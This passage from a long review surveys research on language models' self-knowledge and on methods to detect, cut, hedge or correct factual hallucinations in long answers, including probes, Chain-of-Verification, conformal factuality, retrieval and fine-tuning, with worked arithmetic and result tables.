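Stronger evidence for self-knowledge comes from experiments that change a model's internal activity and observe what it does. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders. These networks break a hidden state into a few active "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

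Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature responds to the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" but not to "Yellow Submarine". The clearest examples were in the middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B has similar features.

Ferrando and colleagues then asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names in each category. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of them, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the model's ability to produce that feature made refusals much rarer. Amplifying the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

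The experiments also suggest that the unknown-name feature reduces how much later parts of the network attend to the name, which they normally do to retrieve facts about it.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related mechanism. Features that lead it to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because the name is unfamiliar. When researchers artificially strengthened the familiar-name features, it named a seemingly random sport. The mechanism is only partly understood, since such interventions need unusually strong changes, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't stop the model from answering a question about Michael Jordan.

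A model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the familiar-name features, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

A familiar-name feature is therefore of limited help with long answers. Almost every claim in a biography is about the same person, so the feature may affect whether a model writes the biography at all, but it can't separate the right dates from the wrong ones. That would require a signal for each fact. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports directions in the hidden states that distinguish facts a model is about to recall correctly from facts it is about to get wrong. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that predicted wrong answers with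 an AUC of 0.73 and is active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information. Both studies used single questions or facts rather than long answers.

### Errors that resemble correct recall

A signal for recall would still miss errors that come from recalling the wrong thing. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which helps a model identify where he studied or worked but can also lead it to write that he was born there. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separated such errors from guesses, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of someone the model has no information about.

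Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 sentences to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name of the person in the sentence to the end of the sentence. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed it as an association error.

Detection methods had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on Llama's guesses but only 0.48 to 0.69 on its errors of association. Part of this gap comes from the sorting, which selects errors that depend on the name as strongly as correct answers do. But other internal measurements, not used in the sorting, also showed that these errors resemble correct recall.

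Errors of association are more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, and 1% for those with the fewest. Guesses made up 34% and 94% respectively. So errors of association, which probes tend to miss, accounted for about 29% of the errors on the most viewed subjects, compared with about 1% on the least viewed. A probe that performs well on biographies of little-known people may do much worse on famous ones.

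### Fact-checking from a model's own parameters

A probe can also check claims that have been separated from their original text. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* compares 18 ways of judging a claim without a search engine, the original question or the rest of the answer. The paper's own method, INTRA, takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all the claim's tokens at each middle layer. A linear classifier turns each average into a probability, and a weighted sum combines the probabilities across layers.

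The researchers trained INTRA on claims made from short answers and tested it on nine collections. Only two come from long answers. One has claims by Llama 3.1 8B about subjects mostly missing from Wikipedia, and the other has claims by Mistral 7B about popular subjects. The table gives AUCs with Llama 3.1 8B as the checking model, except in the last row.

| Method | Llama's own claims, rare subjects | Mistral's claims, popular subjects |
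|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.735 | 0.664 |
| UHead, a detector trained on long answers | 0.742 | 0.712 |
| Asking the model | 0.738 | 0.728 |
| Asking the model, with search results | 0.710 | 0.727 |
| Asking GPT-4.1 | 0.818 | 0.870 |

The first column tests self-knowledge directly, because Llama checks claims from its own long answers. On that collection, asking Llama worked as well as the probes. Over all nine collections, INTRA had a higher average than asking, 0.777 compared with 0.747. It is also faster, taking about 56 milliseconds per claim on an 8-billion-parameter model, while asking takes about 250. With another model, Ministral 8B, INTRA also beat asking on the first collection, by 0.69 to 0.64.

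These results seem to conflict with the experiments on invented names and dates, where probes did much better than questioning. But here the prompt gave the model ten examples and had it write a short explanation before each verdict, which probably helped. INTRA was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on short answers. The linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.85 on long answers when its training data included them. Training only on trivia lowers the AUC by about 0.10, which would bring the probe close to INTRA's 0.735. The texts and labels also differ, so the match may be partly luck.

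The search results in the fourth row didn't improve the verdicts on either collection. The model received only the top five snippets for each claim, and for rare subjects these may contain little of use. GPT-4.1 did much better without search. For catching errors, a more knowledgeable checking model helped more here than access to the smaller model's hidden states.

### More elaborate probes

A linear probe may miss patterns that a small neural network could find. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, compared the two on long answers from Qwen2.5 7B. The network had an AUC of 0.95 and the linear probe 0.90, but at a 10% false alarm rate, the network caught 70% of hallucinated entities and the linear probe caught 69%. These recall figures are safer to rely on, because the paper's accuracy figures match its AUCs to four decimal places,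 so one of those two sets is probably a mistake.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also found little difference between the two kinds of probe, with AUCs that never differed by more than 0.01 across 12 combinations of model and question set. On one of those sets, HaluEval-QA, every probe scored at least 0.997, which suggests that the probes detected a superficial cue more than deep knowledge. ChatGPT wrote the false answers in HaluEval, while the true ones came from an existing question set, so a probe could succeed by telling the two writing styles apart.

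Changing the input to the probe has helped more. Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few artificial tokens into the text and train their values to make the hidden states easier to classify. For Qwen3 32B on trivia questions, this raised the AUC from 0.755 to 0.868. But when they trained detectors on two of three collections (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and tested on the third, the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.63 with or without the extra tokens. These tests used Gemma 3 12B and, like the rest of their work, didn't include long factual answers.

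*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses two probes that run while the model writes. One predicts whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same entity, and the other predicts whether that entity is hallucinated. This lets the system find names and dates without another model marking them first.

### How often is a flag right?

A probe's flags, like a model's own verdicts, are less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose a probe flags 70% of false entities and 10% of true ones, roughly the best result on long answers so far. The table shows what those rates would produce for 1,000 entities.

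| | 20% of entities false | 1% of entities false |
|---|---|---|
| False entities flagged | 140 of 200 | 7 of 10 |
| True entities flagged | 80 of 800 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 7% |

A flag multiplies the odds of an error by seven in both columns, but when only one entity in a hundred is false, 93% of flags are false alarms. The same probe therefore becomes less useful as models make fewer mistakes.

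Catching more errors would hardly help in the second column. Even if the probe found all ten false entities, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of correct flags to 41%, provided the probe still caught seven of the ten.

Current labels are too noisy to confirm such an improvement. The labelling procedure wrongly rejected 15.8% of true entities in the test with planted errors. At that rate, it would mark about 156 of the 990 true entities as hallucinated, along with about eight of the ten false ones. A perfect probe tested against those labels would appear to miss nearly all the entities marked as hallucinated.

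## What is gained by checking, cutting, hedging or looking up doubtful claims?

Measuring a model's confidence in its own claims can help remove errors from a long answer without retraining. In tests so far, the methods removed between about a sixth and about four fifths of the errors, and most also lost some true claims. Errors in which the model has high confidence mostly remain unless something outside the model checks them.

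### Deleting every rejected claim

In the opening section's table of 100 claims, the model endorsed 48 of 60 supported claims and rejected 28 of 40 unsupported ones. Deleting all 40 claims it rejected leaves 60, of which 48 are supported, so precision rises from 60% to 80%. The deletion also removes 12 of the 60 supported claims and leaves 12 unsupported ones in the answer.

With p for factual precision, k for the Self-Known score and u for the Self-Unknown score,

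precision after deletion = kp / (kp + (1 − u)(1 − p))

true claims lost per error removed = p(1 − k) / ((1 − p)u)

In the table, deletion removes 0.43 true claims for each error it removes. If 90 of the 100 claims were supported and the scores stayed the same, deletion would raise precision from 90% to 96%, but it would remove 2.6 true claims for each error. Deletion therefore removes more true claims per error as answers become more accurate.

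The 2023 figures for ChatGPT's biographies show a different problem, which is that the model accepted most of its own errors. Deleting the 102 claims in every 1,000 that it rejected would remove 67 errors and 35 true claims. That is a reasonable trade, but precision would rise only from 58% to 61%, because the other 350 errors would remain.

### Checking a draft with questions

A model can also use its doubts to rewrite an answer. In Chain-of-Verification, the method that Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced, one model does all the work:

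1. It writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that test the draft's claims, such as when the Mexican-American War started and ended.
3. It answers the questions from memory.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the answers.

In one test, Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, had to list people with a certain profession who were born in a certain city. Only about 17% of the names were right. When asked about each person separately, for example where Hillary Clinton was born, the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

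A correct answer about Clinton's birthplace shows that her name doesn't belong on a list of New Yorkers, so the two percentages measure different things. Together, they imply that the model could catch most of its errors. Of 100 names, 83 are wrong. Even if the 70 correct answers included all 17 about the right names, the other 53 would expose at least 53 of the 83 wrong names, or about 64%.

The direction of the question probably explains part of the gap. Text about a politician usually gives the name before the birthplace, but to list politicians born in a given place, the model has to go from the birthplace to the name. Calderon and colleagues found that even much newer models recall facts less well in reverse.

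For biographies, the researchers compared several ways of answering the checking questions. They scored the results with an automatic version of FActScore.

| Version | Factual precision | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question answered in a separate prompt | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Separate prompts, then an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

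Hiding the draft helps because a model that sees a false birthplace in the draft is more likely to repeat it. In a separate prompt without the draft, the model has to answer from its parameters. Having the model explicitly check whether each answer agrees with the draft helped even more than hiding the draft did.

Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. On a harder set of lists, with the draft hidden, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a proposed fact whether it was right or wrong, and an open question doesn't contain a proposed fact.

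But an open question can be about a different fact from the one it is meant to check. In the paper's illustration of the comparison step, a draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, and the checking question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico. The researchers treat the answer, 1836, as inconsistent with the draft. Both dates are correct, so the check would have cast doubt on a true claim.

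The shorter text doesn't seem to explain the gain in precision. Cutting the much longer biographies written by another model, Llama 2 70B, to ten sentences raised precision only from 41.3% to 42.7%. The method is weaker on very rare facts, where PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, still did better. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the check confirms a mistake in the draft if the model's second answer repeats it.

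### Cutting claims with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, let the user choose how often an answer may contain an error, whereas Chain-of-Verification does not indicate how many errors remain. Their method, conformal factuality, requires a confidence score for every claim and a small set of answers whose claims people have labelled.

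1. For each labelled answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. This is the answer's safe threshold.
2. Sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. Pick the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the share of answers that may contain an error and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In each new answer, delete all claims that score below the chosen threshold and merge the rest into a text.

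With 50 labelled answers and an α of 0.2, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, rounded up to 41. Now add a new answer of the same kind. Its own safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. In 41 of 51 cases, or 80.4%, it is no higher than the chosen threshold, so the shortened answer contains no errors. In general,

probability that the shortened answer contains no false claim ≥ 1 − α

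The guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are, because bad scores make the method delete more claims, and an answer with nothing left counts as correct. The guarantee is also an average over all answers. If a system wrote equal numbers of answers about famous and obscure people, it could meet an 80% target with 95% of the answers about famous people free of errors and 65% of those about obscure people.

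The proof assumes that the labelled and the new answers are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. The proof no longer holds if someone sets the threshold on questions about film stars and then uses it for questions about medicines.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 50 people, and labelled the claims themselves with the help of Google. They scored each claim by how many of five new biographies also contained it, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. The method raised the share of biographies without any false claims from about 25% to about 80%, and kept about half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept his profession, his newspaper and his teaching.

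Half the text is a lot to cut, but the standard is strict. If an answer has 15 claims and each has an independent 98.5% chance of being true, the whole answer is free of errors only 80% of the time. The method needed less cutting on questions that people had typed into Google, where removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points, from around 75%.

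*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that filtered answers are often incomplete or unhelpful. It also argues that a model can invent new claims when it merges the remaining ones into fluent text, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's proof assumes that merging adds and removes nothing. Instead of filtering, the 2026 paper proposes drawing whole answers from the model's high-confidence region, so that they don't need repair afterwards.

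*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists ordinary changes that can break exchangeability, such as differently phrased questions, a new model, or a new program for splitting answers into claims. Changing a model's settings can also be a problem, even if the model and the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied two settings in eight small models, the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks tokens) and quantization (which stores the parameters with fewer digits). Tests that used the calibration settings substantially overstated how reliable the method would be after the settings changed.

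### Do models mark their own doubts?

A hedge such as "it is unclear whether" keeps a claim in the text but marks it as doubtful. If the model in the 100-claim example hedged every claim it rejected, all 100 claims would remain, with hedges on 28 errors and 12 true claims. Another 12 errors would be stated without a hedge.

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models hedge in the right places. Its questions name the facts that a long answer must cover, such as a film's director, running time and awards, so that a model can't avoid the difficult ones. To find out what a model knew, the researchers first asked the model about each fact separately five times, and counted the fact as unknown if all five answers were wrong. They then asked for the long answer and told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of.

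These are the results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Unknown facts that it hedged | Hedges that were on unknown facts | Known facts stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 13.8% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 8.3% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.8% | 29.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8% | 40.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.0% | 57.8% | 79.9% |

In long answers, GPT-4 hedged the largest share of unknown facts of all ten models, but it still answered 94% of them without any sign of doubt. Hedging was also rare in short answers, where no model hedged more than 5.4% of its unknown facts.

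The second column of figures is probably too harsh, because a fact counts as known even if only one of five answers was right, and a model that gets a fact right a fifth of the time has good reason to hedge. The first column is harder to excuse. Some of the unknown facts may be false beliefs, which a model has no reason to doubt, but false beliefs are unlikely to explain more than nine in ten of them.

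Showing models examples of hedged answers helped a little. With ten such examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B hedged 12.5% of its unknown facts in long answers, up from 1.1%, but the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 75.8%. In short answers, the same examples made it hedge 86.2% of unknown facts, but it stated only 23.4% of known facts correctly. The examples seem to have taught it to hedge more without teaching it very well when to hedge. Training changes this behaviour more than prompting does.

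All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may hedge better. For a model that doesn't, a program could ask about each claim afterwards and add the hedges.

### Correcting claims with outside evidence

FactCorrector (Carnerero-Cano et al., January 2026) judges claims by evidence from a search instead of the model's own uncertainty. It splits an answer into claims, retrieves passages for each and estimates which passages support or contradict which claims. From these relationships, it calculates the probability that each claim is true. A language model then rewrites the answer, given a list of the false and unverified claims and the relevant passages. The process repeats until precision is high enough or stops improving.

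The researchers also had models correct answers from memory alone, which shows how much the search adds. It added little on VELI5, their own collection of explanations, half written by Reddit users and half containing deliberate errors. FactCorrector raised precision by an average of 21 percentage points across four models, and correction from memory raised it by 17. The models had probably read similar Reddit threads during training.

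The result was different for biographies, where FactCorrector's relative gain in precision averaged 0.39 and that of correction from memory averaged only 0.05. Relative gain is twice the change in precision divided by the sum of the old and new values, so raising precision from 58% to 87% is a gain of 0.4. Correction from memory made the biographies less accurate for two of the four models. On history answers that were already about 89% accurate, it helped none of the models and badly damaged gpt-oss-120b's answers. That fits the arithmetic of deletion, where mistakes about true claims matter more when there are few errors to fix.

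These tests measure general knowledge more than self-knowledge, because other models or people wrote most of the answers. FactCorrector also had an advantage, since the same program guided its corrections and scored the results.

A small human study avoids that problem. On 30 answers from VELI5, people judged that FactCorrector had corrected 67.4% of the false claims. They judged that it had preserved 60.9% of the true claims and failed to preserve 27.7%, with the rest partly preserved or invalid. The answers averaged 2.3 false and 4.4 true claims, so the method fixed about 1.6 errors per answer and lost about 1.2 true claims. Even with evidence from a search, a model can lose true claims when it rewrites the whole text.

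### Steering the model away from errors as it writes

An error that never reaches the page needs no correction. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, steer the choice of tokens with a signal from inside the model. They switched off a block of feed-forward layers and measured how much less likely the model became to write a given token:

δ = log p(token) − log p(token with the layers switched off)

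δ was close to zero for words such as "the" and higher for names and numbers. Very high values were more common for hallucinated tokens than for correct ones. A small probe learned to estimate it, so the model doesn't have to run twice.

While the model writes, the program keeps five possible continuations. It scores each new token by its log-probability, adding 0.3 if δ is between 0.5 and 3 and subtracting 0.5 × (δ − 3) if δ is higher. A token with a δ of 5 therefore loses 1.0 and one with a δ of 1 gains 0.3, which makes the first about 3.7 times less likely relative to the second. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B normally named Finland as the northern European country with the best school test results since 2015, but with steering it correctly named Estonia.

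On biographies, steering raised Llama's factual precision from 47.1% to 67.2% and made generation only 10% slower. It barely helped Mistral 7B (47.0% to 47.9%) or Qwen2.5 7B (40.7% to 40.8%), and an ordinary search over several continuations did slightly better for both.

Even for Llama, the signal may explain only part of the 20-point gain in the main test. In a pilot test with 100 prompts, the program scored 57.8% with the bonus and penalty both set to zero and 61.6% with both active, so the signal added about four points. The rest of the gain in the main test may come from other parts of the procedure, such as its rule for stopping early.

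Ryu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish slips from missing knowledge. Penalizing a wrong token can help the model produce the right one if it knows the fact, but otherwise the penalty may only replace one guess with another.

### Looking up only what the model doubts

A search engine can supply a fact the model lacks, but searching for every claim is slow and expensive. An alternative is to search only when a confidence score is low, for example when the model gives the tokens of a name a low probability. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe an early version of this method, published in 2023 by Neeraj Varshney and others, that finds low-confidence passages, checks and corrects them, and then lets the model continue writing.

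In the 100-claim example, the model's doubts would trigger 40 searches. If every search finds the right fact, 28 errors become true claims and the 12 doubted true claims survive. Precision rises to 88%, compared with 80% after deletion, and no true content is lost. The other 12 errors remain because the model endorses them, so no search takes place. Even with a perfect search engine,

highest possible precision = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − u)

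For ChatGPT's 2023 biographies, this limit is only 65%, because the model doubted so few of its errors.

A stricter threshold would trigger more searches and catch some of the remaining errors. It would do little to catch errors that the model rates as highly as its best-known facts, such as common misconceptions or the high-certainty mistakes that Simhi and colleagues found. The system would have to look up nearly everything to catch those.

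A later check based on the model's uncertainty should skip claims that came from a search, since Gemini rejected such claims in the experiment by Tu and colleagues.

### Error rates with and without browsing

Current chatbots can search the web while they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) measured how much this helps in biographies and two sets of long factual answers from LongFact, one about concepts and one about objects such as people and places. OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each answer and looked them up in batches of ten. The table gives the percentage of claims with errors that OpenAI reported with browsing disabled and enabled.

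| Model | Concepts, off | Concepts, on | Objects, off | Objects, on | Biographies, off | Biographies, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 37.7 | 5.1 |

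Browsing helped most with biographies, where it reduced the error rate by 73% for GPT-5 thinking and 86% for o4-mini. It made less difference on concepts, where o4-mini did slightly worse with browsing. Without browsing, the older GPT-4o had an error rate of 5.6% on biographies, compared with 24.2% for o3.

The fall in errors from o3 to GPT-5 probably doesn't come from much greater knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 thinking answered 55% correctly without the web and o3 answered 54%. Among the smaller models, GPT-5 thinking mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. If these are shares of all questions, GPT-5 thinking mini declined about half of them and o4-mini almost none. GPT-5 models may make fewer errors in biographies largely because they leave out facts they are unsure of, but the card doesn't give the number of claims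 per answer, which would help to test this.

The exact percentages also depend on an automatic grader. In a separate test on real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that its grader agreed with people on only 75% of claims, though it says that when they disagreed, the grader had usually been correct in finding an error. Such noise can't easily explain a difference between 5% and 25%, but a difference between 0.6% and 0.7% is too small to be meaningful.

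A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used a different test, so its results can't be added to this table. The prompts were ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often a new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. It found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially with little reasoning. OpenAI warned that error rates on such difficult conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

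Choosing conversations this way favours new models. Many errors are arbitrary guesses, so another model with the same knowledge would often avoid them by luck. If some of the reported errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself, the comparison favours Astra over Sol.

OpenAI also changed its published numbers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026, in Fortune) reported that OpenAI's launch post first gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. Astra's rate is well below Sol's in every version, but outsiders can't tell what a rate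 of 4.2% means for an ordinary biography.

### Errors removed and true content lost

Precision alone can't rank these methods, because it ignores lost content and depends on how accurate the original text was. It is better to divide the share of errors a method removes by the share of true claims it loses. Deleting claims at random gives a ratio of 1, and deleting them based on a model's verdicts gives u/(1 − k).

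| Method | Text | Errors removed | True claims lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting rejected claims | The 100-claim example | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Deleting rejected claims | ChatGPT's biographies, 2023 | 16% | 6% | 2.7 |
| Stopping when versions disagree | Llama 2 biographies | 82% | 54% | 1.5 |
| Chain-of-Verification, two separate prompts | Llama 65B lists | 77% | 36% | 2.2 |
| Chain-of-Verification with explicit comparison | Llama 65B biographies | 52% | 5% | 9.6 |
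| FactCorrector | VELI5, human study | 67% | 28% | 2.4 |
| Deleting what the best probe flags | Llama 3.3 70B long answers | 72% | 10% | 7.2 |

Most of these figures are calculated from published averages, and the tests differ too much for a strict ranking. Chain-of-Verification's 9.6 probably makes the method look better than it is, because it compares the number of true claims before and after rewriting, and a new true claim can offset the loss of an old one. The probe's figures count names, dates and similar details instead of whole claims. Conformal factuality is missing because its paper doesn't report how many of the deleted claims were true. If 70 of every 100 original claims were true, and almost all of the 50 that were kept were true, the method would have lost about 29% of the true claims.

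When errors are rare, even the best probe flags more true claims than false ones. In 1,000 claims from biographies that GPT-5 thinking wrote without browsing, a probe with the rates in the table would remove about 27 of the 37 errors, along with 96 true claims. Browsing cut the error rate by about the same proportion, and it can replace a wrong fact with the right one instead of leaving a gap.

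## Can a model be trained to state only what it knows?

A model can partly be trained to state only what it knows. In the best results so far, training removed between about half and about three quarters of the errors in long answers, but it also removed between none and almost a third of the true claims. It is less clear that the models learn to consult their own knowledge, because most of the methods reward agreement with web pages. Training can also do harm when it teaches a model new facts.

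### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

After the first stage of training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of example answers. People or other models write these examples, so they can contain facts the model never learned. Researchers had long suspected that training on such facts teaches a model to make things up.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each short question 170 times and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested each copy on other questions.

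The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy fell only as it learned the unknown ones. When half of the training examples were unknown, accuracy on the test questions fell from 43.0% at its early peak to 38.8% after the model had memorised the whole training set. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Each unknown example the model learned lowered accuracy by about as much as a known example raised it.

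Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, and so did removing the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". At the early peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over all questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong without this change. The change removed about 61% of the errors and 16% of the correct answers.

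### Guessing or forgetting?

A fall in accuracy on these tests mostly means that the model can no longer state facts it could state before, not that it has learned to invent facts it never had. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of this loss in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. When they repeated the experiment on newer models, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained only known facts.

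Kaplan and colleagues then taught models invented facts about realistic names, such as a made-up city called Bergadena, and about random codes. The facts about realistic names did damage, and more of them did more damage, but even a million facts about codes did almost none. If fine-tuning simply taught models to answer without knowledge, both kinds should have done damage. They conclude that new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored.

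This explains the forgetting well, but their test covers only facts the model used to know. Fine-tuning could still make a model more willing to guess about everything else. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Katie Kang and others, which found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples they trained on. If those examples contain confident answers, the model will probably answer confidently too.

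The best remedy for forgetting was to penalise the model for drifting from a copy of itself saved early in fine-tuning. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the same penalty cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

The mixture of facts matters as well as their number. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a birth year. When every training example about one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few new examples seriously reduced accuracy if no known ones of the same type remained. The model's attention to the person's name also fell. Adding a few known facts late in training reversed much of the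 harm. These three studies mostly used short questions, so their results may not fully apply to biographies.

### Labelling the reasoning before writing the answer

A long answer contains both facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, so labeling the whole answer "I don't know" is too coarse. *Only Say What You Know* introduces a finer method, Calibration-Aware Generation, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

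1. The model answers 5,000 questions from a Reddit forum, writing its reasoning first.
2. A program splits each sentence of the reasoning into claims and searches the web for evidence. The sentence's score is the share of its claims that the evidence supports.
3. Sentences with a score at or above a threshold get the label "reliable", and the rest get "unreliable". Sentences with nothing to check get a label of their own.
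4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable sentences, and adds nothing new.
5. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. Afterwards it produces both by itself, without a search.
6. A smaller model then goes through a refinement stage. It answers 3,000 more questions, and a larger model that has had the same training supplies its own probabilities for each token. The smaller model learns to match them.

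In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, average precision rose from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer.

The threshold in the third step depends on how bad an error is. Suppose a true claim is worth u₁ and a false one costs u₂. Stating a claim that has a probability p of being true pays off when u₁p is larger than u₂(1 − p), so

threshold = u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

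At a threshold of 0.5, an error counts against an answer as much as a true claim counts for it. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best in the tests. At 0.4, an error counts only two thirds as much as a true claim, and a sentence with five claims is treated as reliable even if the search supports just two of them.

The table gives the averages for Qwen3-8B over five sets of questions. VeriScore is the F1@K from the opening section, here as a percentage.

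| Training | VeriScore | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.63 | 60.24 | 79.44 |
| Declining doubtful questions | 30.24 | 32.47 | 32.14 |
| Reward based on VeriScore | 65.16 | 60.30 | 78.04 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 65.76 | 62.68 | 76.22 |
| Calibration-Aware Generation, supervised stage | 69.11 | 70.84 | 73.08 |
| The same, after refinement | 70.63 | 69.70 | 76.76 |

The supervised stage made the answers more accurate but less complete, and the refinement recovered about half of the lost recall. More than half of the supervised stage's average gain in VeriScore came from biographies, where the score rose from 39.9 to 49.7. On the other four sets, it rose by 1 to 2.5 points.

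The method probably removes more detail than the recall figures show. It shortened Qwen3-8B's final answers by 63%, but recall is capped at 100%, so an answer with twice the expected number of supported claims could lose half of them and keep the same recall.

The labels themselves seem to matter. Training Qwen3-14B on the rewritten answers without labels in the reasoning raised its average score from 67.5 to 69.7, while training with the labels raised it to 73.1. Switching some labels from "unreliable" to "reliable" while the model was working also made its answers longer, so the model uses the labels.

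### Why declining to answer scores so low

Declining to answer had by far the worst score in the table, even though a model that declines makes no errors. F1@K is 0 for any answer without a supported claim, even when refusing is sensible. For example, a model that scores 80 on four questions out of ten and declines the other six averages 32. A model that scores 60 on all ten averages 60, even if its answers contain many errors.

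The low average precision, 32.47, suggests that refusals count as zero in that measure too. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements would be less critical of the model that declines to answer. But each refusal also loses the true claims in the withheld answer, and even a biography of an obscure person usually contains some.

### Training a model to hedge

Hedging is less drastic than declining to answer, because the model can still state what it knows. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to mark doubtful claims. Their team later built UNCLE, the test that showed models rarely hedge without such training.

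The researchers collected the model's own answers about people and other topics, and used FActScore to label each claim as supported or not. They then had GPT-4o rewrite some of the unsupported claims as statements such as "I am not sure when she was born". They first trained the model on these revised answers, then trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The worst answers in these pairs hedged true claims and stated false ones with confidence.

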